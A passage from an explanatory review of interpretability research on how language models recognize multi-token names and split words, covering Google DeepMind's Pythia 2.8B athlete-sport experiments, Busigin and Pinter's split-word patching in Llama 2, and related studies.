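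The similarity after layer 0 depended heavily on the type of token. With ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for most tokens made up of letters, lower for common words such as "and" or "of", and lower still for punctuation. The team's explanation is that a fragment of a word is of little use until the model has joined it to its neighbors, whereas layers can use a comma's position straight away for other purposes, such as summarizing the clause before it. Tokens such as "Jordan" belong to the first group, so names are close to the best case for local processing, and the same early layers may do quite different work at a comma.

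## Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B: testing the hashing hypothesis

Google DeepMind had narrowed the lookup of an athlete's sport down to MLPs 2 to 6, which receive a sum of two token vectors and produce a vector from which a probe can read the sport. The team then investigated how these five layers recognize a pair of names. Its experiments rule out the team's original version of single-step detokenization and the strict form of hash and lookup. They do not rule out a looser form of hash and lookup or at least one variant of single-step detokenization.

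### What each hypothesis predicts

A model that reserved a neuron for every athlete would soon run out of neurons. Under single-step detokenization, each neuron therefore responds to many athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would in effect compute

(Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan)

This neuron would also fire for Tim Jordan and write Duncan's facts. The errors mostly cancel if every athlete has a different set of neurons. For example, suppose 50 neurons fire for Jordan, and each also fires for nine other athletes, whose sports are random among three. All 50 neurons write "basketball" for Jordan, while the other athletes add about 150 writes to each sport. Basketball then leads each of the other sports by about 50, give or take 17. With only one neuron, the lead would be 1, give or take 2.4.

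Each of these neurons reads the name tokens directly and writes the facts directly, so a single MLP layer could do the whole lookup. Five such layers in a model would work in parallel.

Hash and lookup needs at least two stages, and only the later layers contain facts. One neuron in those layers might respond to the codes of all basketball players and another to the codes of everyone who played for a Chicago team, so different facts about Michael Jordan could depend on different neurons.

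| Question about MLPs 2 to 6 | Single-step detokenization | Hash and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Do later MLPs depend on what earlier ones wrote? | No | Yes |
| Do the same neurons matter for every fact about a person? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Which neurons detect the pair of names? | The ones that write the sport | Neurons in earlier layers |
| Can a probe read the sport from the early layers? | Yes, a bit better after each layer | No better than from the tokens, until the lookup starts |
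| Do the early MLPs respond differently to unknown names? | Yes | No |

Google DeepMind used the first three questions to test single-step detokenization and the last two to test hash and lookup. The single-step detokenization answers to the last two questions are inferences from how neurons would work under that hypothesis.

### Cutting the paths between MLPs

A neuron can affect the model's output directly, or indirectly by changing what later layers do. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found both effects in a Pythia 70M neuron that responds to German text. It directly makes common German tokens more probable and enables later neurons to complete common German phrases. Under single-step detokenization, the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 should affect one another very little.

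To check this, the DeepMind team took each pair of MLPs and replaced the earlier MLP's output with its average, but only in the input to the later MLP. All other components, including the attention heads that extract the sport, still received the original output. Performance dropped significantly, especially for paths starting at MLP 2. Using another athlete's values instead of averages gave similar results.

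The damage was much clearer in the model's loss than in its accuracy. Loss measures how much probability the model gives to the right word. This is normal when many components contribute to the same answer, because damaging one of them lowers that answer's probability but rarely changes which sport the model ranks first.

The team points out that the test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. MLP 2 might do something simple to each token separately, such as doubling the surname's vector, without combining the two names. MLP 3 would then have learned to rely on the doubled surname and would work badly without it. Replacing a component's output with its average preserves any constant that later components rely on, as Quirke and colleagues explain, but it removes the doubled part because that differs from surname to surname.

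A more precise test would replace MLP 2's output for "Michael Jordan" with its average output over names starting with "Michael", plus its average over names ending in "Jordan", minus the overall average. This would preserve any change MLP 2 makes to the separate tokens and remove only what is specific to the pair. If the later MLPs still performed worse, MLP 2 would have to be doing part of the combining. Without such a test, the result is fairly weak evidence against single-step detokenization, and Google DeepMind treats it as such.

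### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

If a neuron detects "Michael Jordan" and writes all the facts the model has stored about him, removing that neuron should impair the model's recall of all of them. The team had trouble finding facts besides their sports that Pythia could complete for many athletes, so they concentrated on Jordan. They found nine facts Pythia could complete: his sport, league, team and shirt number, the state where he went to college, the year the NBA drafted him, the year of one of his Olympics, the film *Space Jam*, and the Charlotte team he owned.

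They then replaced the activation of each of the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five MLPs with its average over all 1,500 athletes, one neuron at a time and only at the "Jordan" token. For each neuron and each fact, they recorded the change in the log probability of the answer's first token. This gives one list of effects per fact. If single-step detokenization is right, any two of these lists should be strongly correlated.

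The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year and the Olympic year. This may be because both answers are years, but the team had not predicted it and has no good explanation for it.

Noise could hide a real pattern, because most neurons probably have nothing to do with Jordan. Suppose 500 neurons matter equally for all nine facts, and every measurement includes random noise about a third as large as the effect of one of these neurons. The correlation would then be only about 0.1. But these neurons would still stand out in a scatter plot of one fact against another, and the team saw no apparent relation in the plots.

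A bigger concern is that basketball and the NBA are nearly the same fact. Almost everyone in the NBA plays basketball, so even under hash and lookup, one would expect the neurons for the two facts to overlap. The effects of removing individual neurons on these two facts were also nearly uncorrelated, so either Pythia stores the facts surprisingly separately, or removing single neurons is a poor way to detect sharing. The team mentions that the method could fail if other neurons partly make up for the missing one.

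The result also comes from one person, Jordan, in one model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay et al., 2026) reports single early neurons in Qwen2.5 7B that affect several facts about one entity, which is much closer to what single-step detokenization predicts. The Pythia experiment is evidence against neurons that write all of Jordan's facts at once, but neurons that detect his name and write only one or two facts would fit the low correlations well.

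### Which neurons compute the AND?

Google DeepMind's third test asks whether the neurons that write the sport detect the pair of names themselves or receive the result from earlier neurons. It uses a measure called non-linear excess, inspired by work from Lovis Heindrich and Lucia Quirke. Let A mean that the first name is Michael, and B that the surname is Jordan. The non-linear excess of any number inside the model is

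E(A and B) − E(not A and B) − E(A and not B) + E(neither)

where E is the average over all names of the given kind. The last term is there because a neuron's average activation is usually far from zero. Subtracting this baseline from each of the other three averages leaves it with a plus sign overall.

| Number measured | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Non-linear excess |
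|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Linear: 3 for Michael, 2 for Jordan, plus 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 |

A linear neuron always gets zero, whatever its weights, for the same reason that a linear score cannot separate real players from swapped names.

The change in excess across a neuron's nonlinearity shows whether the neuron computed the AND itself. For example, before its ReLU, the neuron ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1) has values 1, 0, 0 and −1 for the four names in the table, so its excess is zero. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, which raises the excess to 1. If a later neuron reads this result and doubles it, its excess is 2 both before and after its own ReLU, because it only passes on the AND that the first neuron computed.

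The team took about 100 first names and 100 surnames from the athletes with two-token names and ran all of the roughly 10,000 combinations through the model. For each real athlete, they measured how much each neuron's excess rose across the GELU, the smooth version of ReLU that Pythia uses. They multiplied this rise by the neuron's direct effect on the sport through L16H20, the attention head that extracts the sport. They then summed the results across neurons and divided by the total excess in the probe's score for that athlete.

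A neuron's excess can rise across the nonlinearity even when the neuron has detected nothing. For example, if its four values before a ReLU are −5, −3, −3 and −2, the excess is −1. The ReLU turns all four values into zero, so the excess rises to 0. To avoid counting such cases, the team treated a negative excess before the GELU as zero and kept only the neurons whose excess still rose.

If the neurons that write the sport computed all the ANDs themselves, the ratio should be close to 100%. The median was about 23%. The team used the median because the total was zero or negative for some athletes. So for a typical athlete, most of the effect seems to come from ANDs that earlier neurons had already computed.

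The team is wary of relying too heavily on this measure because it is complicated, taking a difference of differences of differences. They changed their minds several times about which neurons to include and how to combine them, but report that the result held up under the alternatives. A GELU also dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, so a neuron could implement an AND by outputting small negative values for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan and zero for Michael Jordan. Attempts to account for this did not bring the ratio anywhere near 1.

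Amplification is a more serious problem. Suppose neurons in MLP 2 detect names directly and write the sport, and later neurons read and amplify that signal. The lookup would still take a single step, but the amplifying neurons would contribute much of the total excess without computing any ANDs. If they amplified the original signal to a little over four times its size, the ratio would be about 23%. Cutting the paths from MLP 2 would also do damage, as it did in the first test.

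Google DeepMind notes that some neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 amplify existing information about the sport and should fail the test. It still considers the 23% strong evidence for a meaningful intermediate step. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis as stated, which has no intermediate step. But a version in which neurons detect names directly and write only some of the facts, which later layers then amplify, could pass all three tests.

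### Signs of the sport in the early layers

A pure hash gives two basketball players unrelated codes, so a probe trained on the codes of some athletes should learn nothing that helps with other athletes. If MLPs 2 to 4 only hashed the names, a probe's accuracy on new athletes would stay flat through these layers and then jump when the lookup began.

After each layer, the team trained a new probe on 80% of the athletes with two-token names and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this with ten random splits because the small test sets made the results noisy. Before any of the five MLPs had run, the probe was right about 50% of the time from the tokens alone. A hashing layer leaves the original sum in the residual stream, so accuracy should have stayed near 50% during hashing.

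Instead, it rose fairly smoothly, both in the five-MLP model and at the last name token of the full model. The representations of athletes who play the same sport must therefore start to share something beyond the tokens in their names well before layer 5, which a hash that doesn't depend on the facts can't explain.

Accuracy rose more sharply between layers 4 and 5, so layer 5 may specialize more in lookup. Part of this rise comes from a single neuron, described below. Accuracy is also an average over athletes, so it could rise smoothly even if Pythia recognized each athlete abruptly, some in layer 2 and others in layer 5. In that case, hashing and lookup would not be cleanly separated by layer, but Pythia could still hash the tokens of any particular athlete's name before looking the athlete up.

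Another test compared the names of real athletes, which Pythia should have learned, with unfamiliar names. The team paired every single-token first name in their set of athletes with every single-token surname, then separated the real athletes from the rest. A hash that works the same way for all names should treat both groups alike, but the MLP outputs were larger for the real athletes' names, even in MLP 1.

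The larger outputs in MLP 1 are surprising, because the team had removed this layer from the simplified model with a modest loss of accuracy. They think MLP 1 helps the later attention heads detect that a name belongs to an athlete, and so that there is a sport to extract, but does not help determine which sport. A few of the supposedly unknown names probably belong to famous people, but spot checks suggested that this had little effect.

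All the unknown names consist of tokens that also occur in athletes' names, so unfamiliar tokens can't explain the difference. Common first names could explain a little of it, since "Michael" appears more often among real athletes than in a list that pairs every first name with every surname. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, also distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar entities. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features in it that respond specifically to known or to unknown ones.

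The difference in size is weaker evidence than the probe result. As Google DeepMind points out, a hash could process common names more efficiently, and this might produce larger outputs without any knowledge of sports. But the size difference contradicts the strict hypothesis, under which hashing does not depend on what the model has learned.

### Measuring how far the layers break the sum

The best evidence for hashing comes from testing whether the MLPs destroy the additive structure of their input. In the input sum, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan have the same midpoint as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs contain the same four tokens. If an MLP preserves this structure, the midpoints of its outputs should also coincide. If it turns every name into an unrelated code, the swapped names should be no closer to the real ones than other unknown names are.

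The team measured the distance between the real pair's midpoint and the swapped pair's midpoint, then divided it by the distance between the real pair's midpoint and the midpoint of two arbitrary unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the MLP has preserved the additive structure, and 1 means the MLP has completely broken it.

Here is an example with outputs of only two numbers:

| Pair of names | First output | Second output | Midpoint | Distance from real pair |
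|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan, Tim Duncan | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | – |
| Michael Duncan, Tim Jordan | (1, −2) | (3, 0) | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Two arbitrary unknown names | (6, −1) | (4, −3) | (5, −2) | 5 |

The measure is 3/5, or 0.6, so this MLP would be 60% of the way to completely breaking the structure.

Most of the five Pythia MLPs scored between 60% and 70%, with MLP 2 slightly lower. The score for the residual stream, which still contains the original sum, rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

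Any nonlinear function breaks additive structure to some extent, so the team repeated the test after randomly shuffling the MLPs' weights and biases. The shuffled MLPs reached only 20% to 40%. Training therefore made the layers considerably more nonlinear on names than they would be by chance. Google DeepMind takes this as a sign that breaking the structure is part of the layers' function, not just a side effect of their nonlinearity.

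This claim seems a bit strong, because training could make the MLPs more nonlinear even if the model had no use for a hash. A trained neuron that detects a name, a phrase or almost anything else tends to respond sharply to some inputs and not to others, while a shuffled neuron no longer lines up with particular tokens.

A second control is more favorable to hashing. When the team started with unknown names and swapped their surnames, the results did not change significantly. If the MLPs produced output specific to a combination of first name and surname only for known people, four unknown names should have kept much more of their additive structure. The hashing hypothesis predicts this result, since the output for an unknown name like "Michael Duncan" also seems to be more than the sum of its tokens' contributions.

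The percentages make the codes look more independent than they are, because they compare distances. Suppose each output consists of a part for the first name, a part for the surname and a part specific to the pair, and these parts are uncorrelated. Swapping the surnames cancels the first two parts, while the comparison with arbitrary names leaves all three. Squaring the measure therefore gives the pair-specific share of the variation between names:

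| Vector | Measure | Pair-specific share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of most trained MLPs | 60–70% | 36–49% |
| Outputs of shuffled MLPs | 20–40% | 4–16% |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% | about 9% |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% | about 25% |

By this rough calculation, more than half of the variation in the trained MLPs' outputs still comes from the separate tokens. If the first name and surname contribute equally, the vectors for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith start with a cosine similarity of 0.5 (after subtracting the average), which falls only to about 0.38 by the end of layer 6. Under hash and lookup, it should be near zero. Later neurons could still respond only to the pair-specific part, so this doesn't rule out hashing, but the full vectors for names that share a token are far from orthogonal.

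The team thinks the broken structure also matters beyond names. An MLP that receives separate features for "this is the word *the*" and "this is a mathematical text" will tend to produce an output specific to their combination, even if the model never uses it. Researchers who find a feature for "*the* in a mathematical text" may therefore be looking at a side effect.

### A neuron for baseball

Most of the computation seemed to involve many neurons, but one neuron stood out. L5N6045, which is neuron 6,045 in layer 5, responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. If you pick a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, the neuron is more active on the baseball player 89.3% of the time. (This score is called the ROC AUC, and guessing would give 50%.)

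Such a neuron is unlikely to turn up by luck, even among 50,000. If about a third of the 1,500 athletes played baseball and the neurons responded at random, the best of them would score only about 57%.

The neuron also affects Pythia's answers through head L16H20, making "baseball" more probable and "football" less probable. Replacing its activation with the average raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The geometric mean of the probability Pythia gives to "baseball" fell from about 85% to 75% and 57%, respectively. Setting the neuron to zero probably does more damage because the average activation still gives "baseball" some support.

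The neuron could be looking up who plays baseball, or only amplifying what earlier layers have found. Its weights show some amplification. The direction it reads has a cosine similarity of 0.456 with the direction it writes, 0.22 with the direction that L16H20 turns into "baseball", and 0.184 with the direction that favors baseball over the other two sports. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a similarity of around 0.02, so all three values are well above chance.

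To test whether amplification fully explained the neuron's performance, the team removed these three directions from its input weights. Its score fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so the neuron mostly relies on something else. The experiment can't distinguish between two possibilities. The neuron could be using information about individual players, as in a lookup table, or earlier layers may represent baseball in some other direction, which the neuron reads and converts into the one that L16H20 uses.

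Outside lists of athletes, the neuron responds to more than baseball. In news articles, it was active in baseball-like contexts and, to some extent, for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

These responses may be less random than they look. The heading may have come from an article about baseball, but the team couldn't easily identify the source. A reader of Google DeepMind's write-up suggested that "goal" is evidence against American football, which has no goalkeepers. The neuron does suppress football. The team didn't study the neuron's behavior on general text in much detail, but thinks it is unlikely to represent baseball alone.

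### An experiment that misled its authors

One team member thought they had found a way to distinguish lookup from amplification. If L5N6045 works as a lookup table, it should respond to information unique to each baseball player. They removed from an athlete's vector every component that could be built from the vectors of the other 1,500 or so athletes, which eliminated about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. It seemed that the remainder could contain only information unique to that athlete.

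The baseball neuron still scored about 60% on these remainders, significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. This looked like evidence that the neuron had memorized individual players.

However, removing everything that can be built from the other athletes' vectors does not necessarily remove what the athletes share. Suppose every baseball player's vector is the same "baseball" direction plus random noise ten times as long. Averaging 500 such vectors reduces the noise to about 0.45 times the length of the shared part, so the average still points about 24 degrees away from the "baseball" direction. Other combinations of the vectors come somewhat closer, but none matches it exactly.

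Each player's remainder therefore still contains a little of the shared direction. A neuron that only amplified this direction could score above 50% without having memorized any players, so the 60% is compatible with both explanations. The team published the experiment as a lesson for others and noted that one member had considered the alternative explanation obvious all along.

### What remains of hash and lookup

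The rising probe accuracy and the larger outputs for known names both contradict the strict hypothesis. Google DeepMind had expected this, because even if a model started with a pure hash, further training would tend to make the codes of known people more prominent and easier to tell apart.

The remaining hypothesis is partial hash and lookup, which the team thinks its evidence broadly supports. Under this hypothesis, the mechanism is mostly a hash followed by a lookup, but the early layers already contain some information about the sport, which the later layers greatly reinforce.

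The partial hash and lookup hypothesis could fit almost any result. If the probe's accuracy had stayed flat until layer 5, that would have supported hashing. Accuracy rose smoothly instead, so the early layers must be doing some lookup too, which the hypothesis also allows. No amount of early lookup would refute it, because it doesn't specify how much of the work is hashing.

The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified how much the final answer depends on codes that contain no information about the sport. Researchers could keep the token information and any sign of the sport in the outputs of MLPs 2 to 4, remove everything else that is specific to the pair, and see whether the later layers still produce the right answer. If they did, a direct lookup followed by amplification would be the better explanation; if not, the model would seem to need the codes. This test requires finding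 every direction in which the early layers represent the sport, though, and the baseball neuron shows that this is difficult.

Evidence against one hypothesis also provides little support for the other. Nanda and colleagues describe both as fairly idiosyncratic guesses, based largely on Nanda's intuition, and note that there are many other possibilities.

The data are too limited to choose between these possibilities. Each of the 1,500 facts is a choice among three sports and contains at most 1.6 bits, so together they contain at most about 2,400 bits. A single neuron in these layers has 2,560 input weights, and there are about 50,000 neurons. Very different sets of weights could therefore give the right sport for every athlete.

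Later work has not filled this gap for names. According to Busigin and Pinter, models reassemble split words in two stages, with attention bringing in a signal from the earlier pieces and an MLP then combining it with the last piece. Their method compares each split word with its single-token version, which a name like "Michael Jordan" doesn't have, and they leave open whether the same mechanism handles such names.

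## Rebuilding split words in Llama 2 and other models

Llama 2's vocabulary contains "poor" as a single token, but also "po" and "or". Busigin and Pinter took thousands of English words like this, fed the fragments to the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, and checked whether the model ended up in the same internal state as with the single token.

A tokenizer normally splits the same text the same way every time, so "po" followed by "or" should be rare in Llama 2's training data. Even so, *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their benchmark performance on randomly re-split text.

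### Comparing split words with intact ones

Busigin and Pinter run the model once on the split word and once on the intact one. From each run, they take the last token's vector after layer 30, the second-to-last layer. They call the cosine similarity between the two vectors canonicity.

When canonicity is high, the model usually treats the split word like the intact one. The most probable next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. The position of the split matters a lot. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts fitting words such as "technology", but after "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would turn the stray "d" into "draft" or "diet".

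The researchers built about 12,700 pairs of split words to separate the role of attention from that of the MLPs. Each pair has one high-canonicity word and one low-canonicity word, which share one token.

| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or, "poor" (0.91) | err + or, "error" (0.48) |
| First | fo + lder, "folder" (0.94) | fo + od, "food" (0.51) |

They then patched one component's output at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. For the first pair in the table, the score measures how far this moves the "error" run towards the vector for the intact word "poor". A score of 0% means no change, and 100% means the patched run gets as close as "po" + "or" does.

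| Output copied | Pairs with different first tokens | Pairs with different last tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
| Layer 1 MLP | at most 28% | 53% |

Layers count from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer. The 53% for attention corresponds to a rise in similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with an average of 0.91 for the successful splits. With the patch, the model's top next token matched that of the source word in 27.6% of runs, up from 3.5%. The figure for the successful splits was 60.4%.

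The researchers base their two-stage account on these results. The evidence for the attention stage is convincing. When they made the same patch between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed only 6% of the gap, against 51% for split words on the same measure. (The 1% in the table is close to inevitable, since attention has little to transfer when both words start with the same token.)

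The evidence about the MLP is weaker. In the "folder" and "food" pair, the MLP receives "lder" in one run and "od" in the other, so its outputs would differ even if they didn't depend on "fo". Copying over a strong "lder" signal might be enough for later layers to build "folder" themselves. When both words end in "or", any part of the MLP's output that depends only on "or" is the same in both runs, and the patch has a much smaller effect.

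Busigin and Pinter's control used unrelated words and closed 12% of the gap. A better control would copy the MLP's output from another word ending in "lder", such as "holder", into the "food" run. If this moved the run towards "folder" just as much, the MLP's output would contain little specific to the pair of tokens.

### What the attention heads write

Heads 24, 27 and 28 in layer 1 do most of the copying. Together they close 39% of the gap, although head 27 alone closes only 17% and heads 24 and 28 as a pair close 7%. The effect comes from the content the heads carry over from the first token. Patching their attention weights changes almost nothing.

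The vectors these heads write point slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Two random directions in Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the alignment is probably real but very weak. Busigin and Pinter describe it as a nudge towards the right word.

Head 27 writes nearly identical vectors for "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od" (the similarity averages 0.998 over such pairs), so it can't be favoring "folder" over "food". It more likely favors whatever words starting with "fo" have in common.

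The simple sum in Pythia also requires a vector that depends only on the first token, since attention there contributes the same F(Michael) whatever the surname. Layer 1 attention as a whole fits this pattern less closely. Its outputs have a similarity of 0.95 when two words share the first token, but 0.74 even when they don't.

### Does a smooth response rule out retrieval?

Setting the layer 1 MLP's output at the last token to zero lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Zeroing the layer 0 MLP had a similar effect, but zeroing an MLP beyond layer 3 changed little. Busigin and Pinter then multiplied the layer 1 output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly to its peak at α = 1, the normal setting, and then fell. They take this smooth change as evidence against discrete retrieval.

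Some algebra shows why the experiment can't support that conclusion. With r for everything else in the residual stream, aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and vᵢ for its output vector, the stream after the MLP is

r + α(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …)

Scaling by α happens after the neurons activate and doesn't change the MLP's input, so the same neurons are active in the same proportions at every α.

Suppose the MLP were a perfect lookup table, with one neuron that fires only for "po" + "or". Let the intact word's vector point along (1, 0), the rest of the stream be (4, 3), and the neuron write (2, −3).

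| α | Stream after the MLP | Similarity to the intact word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | (5, 1.5) | 0.96 |
| 1 | (6, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (8, −3) | 0.94 |
| 4 | (12, −9) | 0.80 |

The curve rises smoothly, peaks at 1 and falls, much like the measured curve, even though the neuron is as discrete as possible.

Scaling could produce a step in a real model because the vector still has to pass through many nonlinear layers. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's vector to another's after the first layer. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output of a small Qwen2 model stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. But the later layers caused the jump, which would appear whether the earlier neurons had responded sharply or gradually. Averaging can also hide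 steps, since the mean over thousands of words would look smooth even if every word had a sharp step at a different α.

A more useful experiment would vary the MLP's input, moving the layer 1 attention output in steps from its value for "err" + "or" to its value for "po" + "or", and record individual neurons. If retrieval is discrete, some neurons should switch on abruptly along the way.

It is also unclear who holds the view that Busigin and Pinter reject. They cite *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), which treats each neuron's input vector as a key, its output vector as a value, and the layer's output as a weighted sum of values. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. For at least 68% of inputs, the layer's output most favored a token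 that was not the top token of any single neuron. This is retrieval only in a loose sense, and the account predicts a smooth response to scaling.

### An inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) give the other disputed account in *From Tokens to Words*. They propose that a model has an inner lexicon, a store of words much larger than its token vocabulary, and that the MLPs retrieve whole words from it. They call this lexicon "soft" because several vectors combine to form a word and more than one layer may supply it.

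In their main experiment, they also split words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B. At each layer, they checked which token's input embedding was closest to the vector at the last fragment. For 93% of the words, the closest token was the original word in at least one layer. With typos, which also break words into unusual fragments, the figure was 66%, and the MLP outputs pointed to the correct word a few layers before the residual stream did.

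To test whether these outputs matter, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that pointed to the whole word. Removing these outputs, only about 5% of the layers' total, reduced the share of words the researchers could read from the stream from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect.

This result is partly circular, because the researchers removed the vectors that pointed to "eating" and then found that the stream pointed to "eating" less often. The result also leaves open whether the MLPs retrieved "eating" as a stored item or built it from "eat" and "ing" by a general rule, which would need no lexicon entry.

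Kaplan and colleagues also compared real words with nonwords, which bears more directly on hashing. They shuffled the tokens of real words to make plausible nonwords, then used nearest neighbors to classify each item's vector as a word or nonword. In the first few layers of Llama 2 7B, the classifier did little better than chance. Its accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89%. The hash-and-lookup hypothesis predicts this rise, since only the lookup, which follows the hash, should distinguish words from nonwords. But nearest neighbors are a crude measure, and in the early layers they may mostly reflect shared tokens.

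Using a linear probe, Busigin and Pinter could already predict after layer 2 whether the model would rebuild a split word. Given one success and one failure, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time. But this comparison used only the top and bottom fifths by canonicity, and the probe may have learned that words ending in certain tokens, such as a lone "d", tend to fail.

Some models may need more nonlinear computation than others to combine the parts of a word. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran the two parts of a word through each model separately, added their vectors, and tested whether a rotation fitted on other words would map the sum to the intact word's vector. The match was good at most depths in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, but in Llama 3 it was lost almost immediately after the embeddings. Peng and colleagues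 suggest that Llama 3 combines the parts nonlinearly or memorizes whole words. When they ran the parts through the model together, the sum matched well in Llama 3's middle layers too, so the early mismatch is weak evidence about how Llama 3 processes a word that is actually split.

### Longer words and other models

Longer words need more layers, and most of the increase comes with the third token. Busigin and Pinter took pairs of words that differed only in their first token and copied the whole residual stream at the last token from one word to the other, one layer at a time. In Llama 2, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words, and layer 6 for six-token words.

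Part of the information travels through the middle tokens. When the researchers replaced the vectors at all the middle positions of five-token words with those from the failed run, canonicity at the last token fell by up to 21%. Each position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later with each successive token.

The middle positions may hold more than a copy of the first token. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, used Patchscopes to look for partial words and found that models tend to assemble a word from its beginning. For "Layla", split into "L", "ay" and "la", they could read "Lay" at the second token in the first layer and the full name at the last token in the fifth layer. They saw the same pattern in several languages, including Gujarati. Vicuna similarly resolved "Diana, Princess of Wales" in stages, but it started from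 the end of the phrase.

The number of layers also varies a lot between models. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models and found that this number varied with how each model represents position. GPT-2 and other older models learn a vector for each absolute position and add it to the embedding. Most newer models use rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. BLOOM penalizes attention more as that distance grows.

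| How the model represents position | Models | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | layers 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| Distance penalty | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

These are the first layers at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. The models did not split this way by size, width, tokenizer or training data. GPT-2's slower buildup may help explain why zeroing its early attention did so little damage to facts about a name.

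Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary model can easily attend to exactly the previous token, whereas a model with absolute positions first has to compute which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation, and the results of an earlier study of GPT-2 fit it badly.

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examines the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 using only its weights. The input to this layer is a token embedding plus a position vector, so each attention score splits into separate terms for tokens, positions and mixtures of the two. The position terms favored nearby tokens, so even the first layer of a model with absolute positions is somewhat sensitive to the distance between tokens.

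The token term, roughly the product e(current)·W·e(earlier) with a fixed matrix W for each head, measures how strongly the current token draws attention to an earlier one. For "iens", head 7's two highest-scoring tokens out of 50,257 were "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", its top three were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Across the vocabulary, the head's scores predicted which pairs of tokens occur together in real text.

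The weight this head gives to "Michael" therefore depends on the surname, which is impossible with the simple sum in Pythia. Attention in GPT-2 may do a little of the pair recognition that only the MLPs can do in Pythia. However, Kamoda and colleagues studied only one layer and no MLPs. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, copying the stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, so the first layer probably only starts the process.

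Rotary encoding doesn't guarantee early assembly either. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split whole questions into single characters. Gemma 2 9B rebuilt most of the words in its early layers. Llama 3.2 3B, which also uses rotary encoding, rebuilt about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest only in its middle to late layers. Yang and colleagues found no single architectural feature that explained the differences between model families.

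### From words to names

Kaplan and colleagues also tested naturally split words, which Busigin and Pinter's method excludes. They prompted Llama 2 to repeat each word from the vector at its last token. Llama 2 repeated 77% of the words using the vector from at least one layer, but repeating a word requires only its spelling.

The test closest to fact lookup used countries. Llama 2 completed "The capital of" a country correctly 95% of the time with the name intact and 88% with the name split in two. Removing the few MLP outputs that pointed to the country's name lowered this to 41%, while removing the same number at random lowered it only to 74%. The model apparently needs to rebuild the name before it can recall the capital.

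This looks like the two stages of hash and lookup, except that the intermediate vector resembles the country's existing token embedding, which the rest of the model has learned to use, rather than an arbitrary code. A split word's spelling identifies it, so the early layers can approximate a vector that already exists. "Michael Jordan" has no such embedding, and nothing in the two names suggests basketball, so the early layers have to produce a new vector for him. The split-word experiments can't show whether that vector starts out as a meaningless code or already contains facts.

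## Neurons that respond to one entity in Qwen2.5

The simplest way to build a new vector for "Michael Jordan" would be with a neuron that recognizes the name. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, saw early neurons that looked like this. Some fired on the last token of a split word, such as "Trend" + "ing", and others on the last token of a compound word or a famous person's name. The models they studied used an unusual activation function that lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. The team had made almost no progress in understanding early neurons in ordinary models. They judged neurons by the passages that activated them most, and later warned that this shows only what a neuron responds to when it fires strongly.

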